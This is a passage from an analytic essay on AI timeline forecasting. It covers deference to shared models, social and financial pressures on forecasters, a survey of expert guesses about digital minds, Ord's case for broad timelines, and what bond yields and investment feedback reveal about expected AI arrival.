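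The other names in the survey weren't independent sources either. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended Cotra's method as a useful way to set limits on the date, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. Clarke and McCaffary put Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra in one cluster for reasons like this. They gave Kokotajlo his own cluster, but he has since recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the inputs and getting a median of about 2030. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by twenty years while using the same model, and any error in its structure affects both.

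METR's time horizons may now play a similar role. The first AI Futures model used them to estimate how much computation an automated coder would need, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Someone who consults that model and then extrapolates METR's trend to get a second forecast is using much of the same data twice.

### Fear of looking foolish, and reasons to sound urgent

Social pressure could push AI forecasts in either direction. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that people were waiting to take AGI seriously until it was socially safe. He starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke came into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

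The students may just have been learning from the others, as the diners did in Banerjee's model, since two calm people are some evidence that there is no fire. Yudkowsky thinks the main reason they didn't react was fear of looking panicky. He points out that people readily leave a building when an alarm rings, although an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. The alarm makes it acceptable to leave because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expected no such signal for AGI, because people could dispute every sign of it.

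Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky concluded that their long timelines didn't come from any model of progress, and he thought that most claims that AGI was near had no model behind them either. His question is a good one to ask a forecaster, but a silence at one conference is weak evidence about a whole field.

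By 2025 the fear of looking foolish had faded, at least in some circles. In January of that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said publicly that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Yudkowsky's claim that the signs would remain open to dispute has held up better. In February 2026 *Nature* published a piece arguing that the best existing systems already counted as AGI, and many people disagreed.

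Short timelines also attract money, since a founder who says that a breakthrough is five years away can raise more than one who says fifty. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of more than a billion euros, but 2019 ended without a simulated human brain. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. Japan started a large project to build intelligent computers in 1982, and some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government money.

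Critics can face a subtler pressure to propose an alternative. When Gary Marcus publicised the weaknesses of deep learning in 2018, some researchers answered that he had none to offer. That is a fair complaint about how useful his criticism was, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

Both of these arguments are a little too convenient, because anyone can use them to dismiss an opponent's forecast without examining it. A company head may have a financial reason to say 2027 and also be right. Evidence that people's private forecasts differ from their public ones would be more telling, but there is little of it.

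In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra said she might be moving too slowly towards short timelines, because a big revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines, which helped justify their choice of career. For two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early, although she thought most people in the world would call them too early. This is somewhat circular, because members of a community deferred to Cotra's forecast while members of much the same community told her which way to revise it.

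### Guessing what colleagues think

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on digital minds in early 2025. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Each expert gave a probability that such a system would exist by 2040 and then guessed their own group's median answer. Accurate guesses counted towards their pay.

| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
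|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science (20) | 33% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7) | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise (4) | 32% | 31.5% |

The guesses all fall between 30 and 42 per cent, while the actual medians range from 15 to 50.5. So the groups had a fairly similar picture of expert opinion, and for some of them it was wrong. If the AI experts had simply conformed to opinion as they saw it, they would have put their own probability near 32 per cent, but at least half of them put it at 50 or more.

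Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. The AI experts may have believed they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that other people were too cautious. They may have kept quiet in public about short timelines, so each thought the view was rarer than it was, roughly as Yudkowsky described. People who expected digital minds soon may also have been more likely to take part. Only the AI experts' gap was clearly larger than chance would explain, though there were too few forecasters to test theirs. The question was also about consciousness, and people may feel freer to disagree about that than about AGI.

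In a more recent example of deference, one participant took a figure of 0.1 per cent from the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long and used it as a lower bound for the chance of digital minds by 2030. But Sebo and Long had chosen that figure to be generous to sceptics, and had said that the real chance was much higher. Anyone who copied it from the participant without that explanation could easily mistake it for an expert's best guess.

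### The case for deferring

Deferring to a careful forecast can still be more reliable than working out a timeline from scratch. Cotra spent more than a year on her report, and someone who spends half an hour on the question will probably make worse mistakes than hers. Few people can check a model that combines neuroscience, chip prices and the economics of research, and even an expert in one of these has to trust other people's judgment on the rest.

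Clarke accepts this, and asks only that people say whom they are following. "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" is enough, though a fuller statement would also give the forecaster's own view before deferring. Suppose a forecaster's own reading of the evidence points to 2060, but she gives equal weight to Ajeya Cotra's 2040 and plans for 2050. A listener who has already read Cotra and hears only the 2050 figure will count Cotra's estimate twice, but can avoid this if the forecaster also reports her own 2060 estimate.

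Deference and independent judgment are hard to separate in practice. Accepting an argument because it is convincing doesn't count as deference, but people who expect AGI by 2030 mostly pass on arguments for that view. A forecaster could weigh everything she hears with care and still end up with her friends' date because she never heard the other side. Listing the main arguments and data behind her forecast would help more than labelling it independent, because others could then see what it shares with other forecasts.

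### Broad timelines

People who don't know which expert to trust could give some weight to each. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He says that equally well-informed people will understand the question better than you do about half the time, and that being sure of a narrow range means treating this as very unlikely.

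He adds that many of the experts have wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks such a wide range should change what people do. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He also warns politicians against picking whichever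 date in the range suits them, like a mayor who assumes that a volcano won't erupt next year when there is a 20 per cent chance that it will.

Someone could accept the whole range of arrival dates and still prepare mainly for the early ones, because they leave less time and fewer people are ready for them. Ord agrees that the world should do more to hedge against early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take longer.

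Ord relies on how much the experts disagree, not on what they agree about, so he isn't using Keynes's second technique in its plain form. But averaging experts' forecasts could become a convention of its own. Suppose ten forecasters all say 2050, and one of them finds good evidence for 2030. If she publishes 2030, the average moves to 2048. If she is in the habit of publishing the average instead, she says 2048, and the published average moves only to 2049.8, a change of about ten weeks when her own view changed by twenty years.

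Deferring to experts also requires choosing which ones. Ord suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts of Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, would be a reasonable choice. Their medians differ considerably, but two of the three had worked with the same model. Any error the forecasts share will remain in the mixture, even if it covers a wide range.

Yudkowsky raises a more awkward objection in his essay, that the few people who know most decide when a technology arrives. In 1939 Enrico Fermi doubted that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible. Three months before he ran the first one in 1942, he could see how to do it, while most physicists had no idea. Averaging their opinions with his would have given a poor forecast. This is a strong argument against giving every expert equal weight, but outsiders in 1942 didn't know to ask Fermi. Ord's wide range still seems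 the better choice for someone who can't tell which experts know most.

### What interest rates say about AI

Investors have money at stake, so their forecasts might be more careful than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. If investors expect AI to make people much richer, an extra pound in thirty years will matter less to them than a pound now, so they will want a high return for lending. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save, which also pushes rates up. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI is a long way off or investors have badly misjudged it.

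A rough calculation shows how much such a rate can reveal. Let $p$ be the chance that a pound in thirty years will be worth almost nothing to the lender, because she is either very rich or dead. A bond that pays out then is worth only $1-p$ times what it would otherwise be, and its yearly yield rises by about

$$-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{30}.$$

| Chance $p$ | Addition to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
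| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |

Low interest rates are therefore hard to explain if investors are fairly sure that transformative AI will arrive within thirty years. But investors could still think there is a 10 per cent chance of it, because that would raise rates by only 0.4 points, and dozens of other things move rates by that much.

The market could also remain wrong. Suppose an investor is certain that AI will transform the world in 2035, and bets on higher interest rates. If AI makes everyone rich, she will have little need for her winnings, and if it kills everyone, she won't collect them. She can profit before then only if other investors adopt her view, so she has to guess what they will think, much like the readers in Keynes's newspaper contest. Someone who trusts the bond market on AI is therefore assuming that enough investors have thought about the question and found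 it worth betting on.

Economists also disagree about whether expecting AI should raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth just means more of today's goods, people have little reason to save for it, but they might save a lot for something new, such as a treatment that adds twenty years to their lives.

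Growth can also lower rates if people don't know who will get it. Suppose the value of an extra pound to someone is one divided by her income. If AI doubles everybody's income, a future pound is worth half as much as one today, and lenders want a high return. Now suppose that each person has an even chance of ending up with 3.5 times her income or with half of it. The average still doubles, but a future pound is worth

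$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3.5}+\tfrac{1}{0.5}\right)=1.14$$

times as much as one today. People then save in case they lose out, and rates fall.

The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled AI both raising and lowering interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumed that a household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived, and found that expecting AI raised rates substantially. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper of his in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In that model, the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent. Maresca advises caution about treating bond yields as a sign of what the market expects from AI.

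The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the reasoning of Chow and his colleagues, this means investors had become less convinced that AI would transform the world, which would be an odd response to a better AI. In Maresca's newer model, yields fall slightly when investors become more convinced. The study also covered few releases, and other news moves bonds in the same weeks. A forecaster therefore can't infer an AI timeline from bond yields without first deciding which model to believe.

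### Forecasts that attract investment

A forecast of high copper prices can prove wrong because firms respond by opening more mines. A forecast that AI will soon be very profitable can instead speed up AI progress, because investors who believe it pay for more chips and researchers. Cotra cited this effect as one reason for her 2022 revision. Her first model had extended past trends in research, but she came to think that profitable early products would attract more money than those trends allowed for.

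Astral Codex Ten's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms. If investors had been less convinced and computation had only doubled each year, while algorithms improved as before, effective computation would have grown sixfold a year. Growing by twelve powers of ten would then have taken about 15 years instead of 12. The real delay might be longer, since researchers also need computation to find better algorithms.

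Believing that transformative AI is near isn't enough to bring it about. If present methods can't produce it at any affordable scale, more investment will only help people discover this sooner. Investors' confidence can also collapse, and if they have mostly been copying one another, it could collapse as suddenly as Keynes described. AI would then take longer to arrive even though nobody had learned anything new about the technology. Forecasts of early arrival might also cause delay if they persuade governments to restrict the supply of chips.

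AI forecasts are harder to score because they can influence investment in AI. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2032, after a decade of spending that forecasts of early arrival helped to justify. A forecaster who predicted 2032 will get a better score than one who predicted 2036. But the second forecaster may have understood the technology just as well and predicted a later date because she expected investors to be more cautious.
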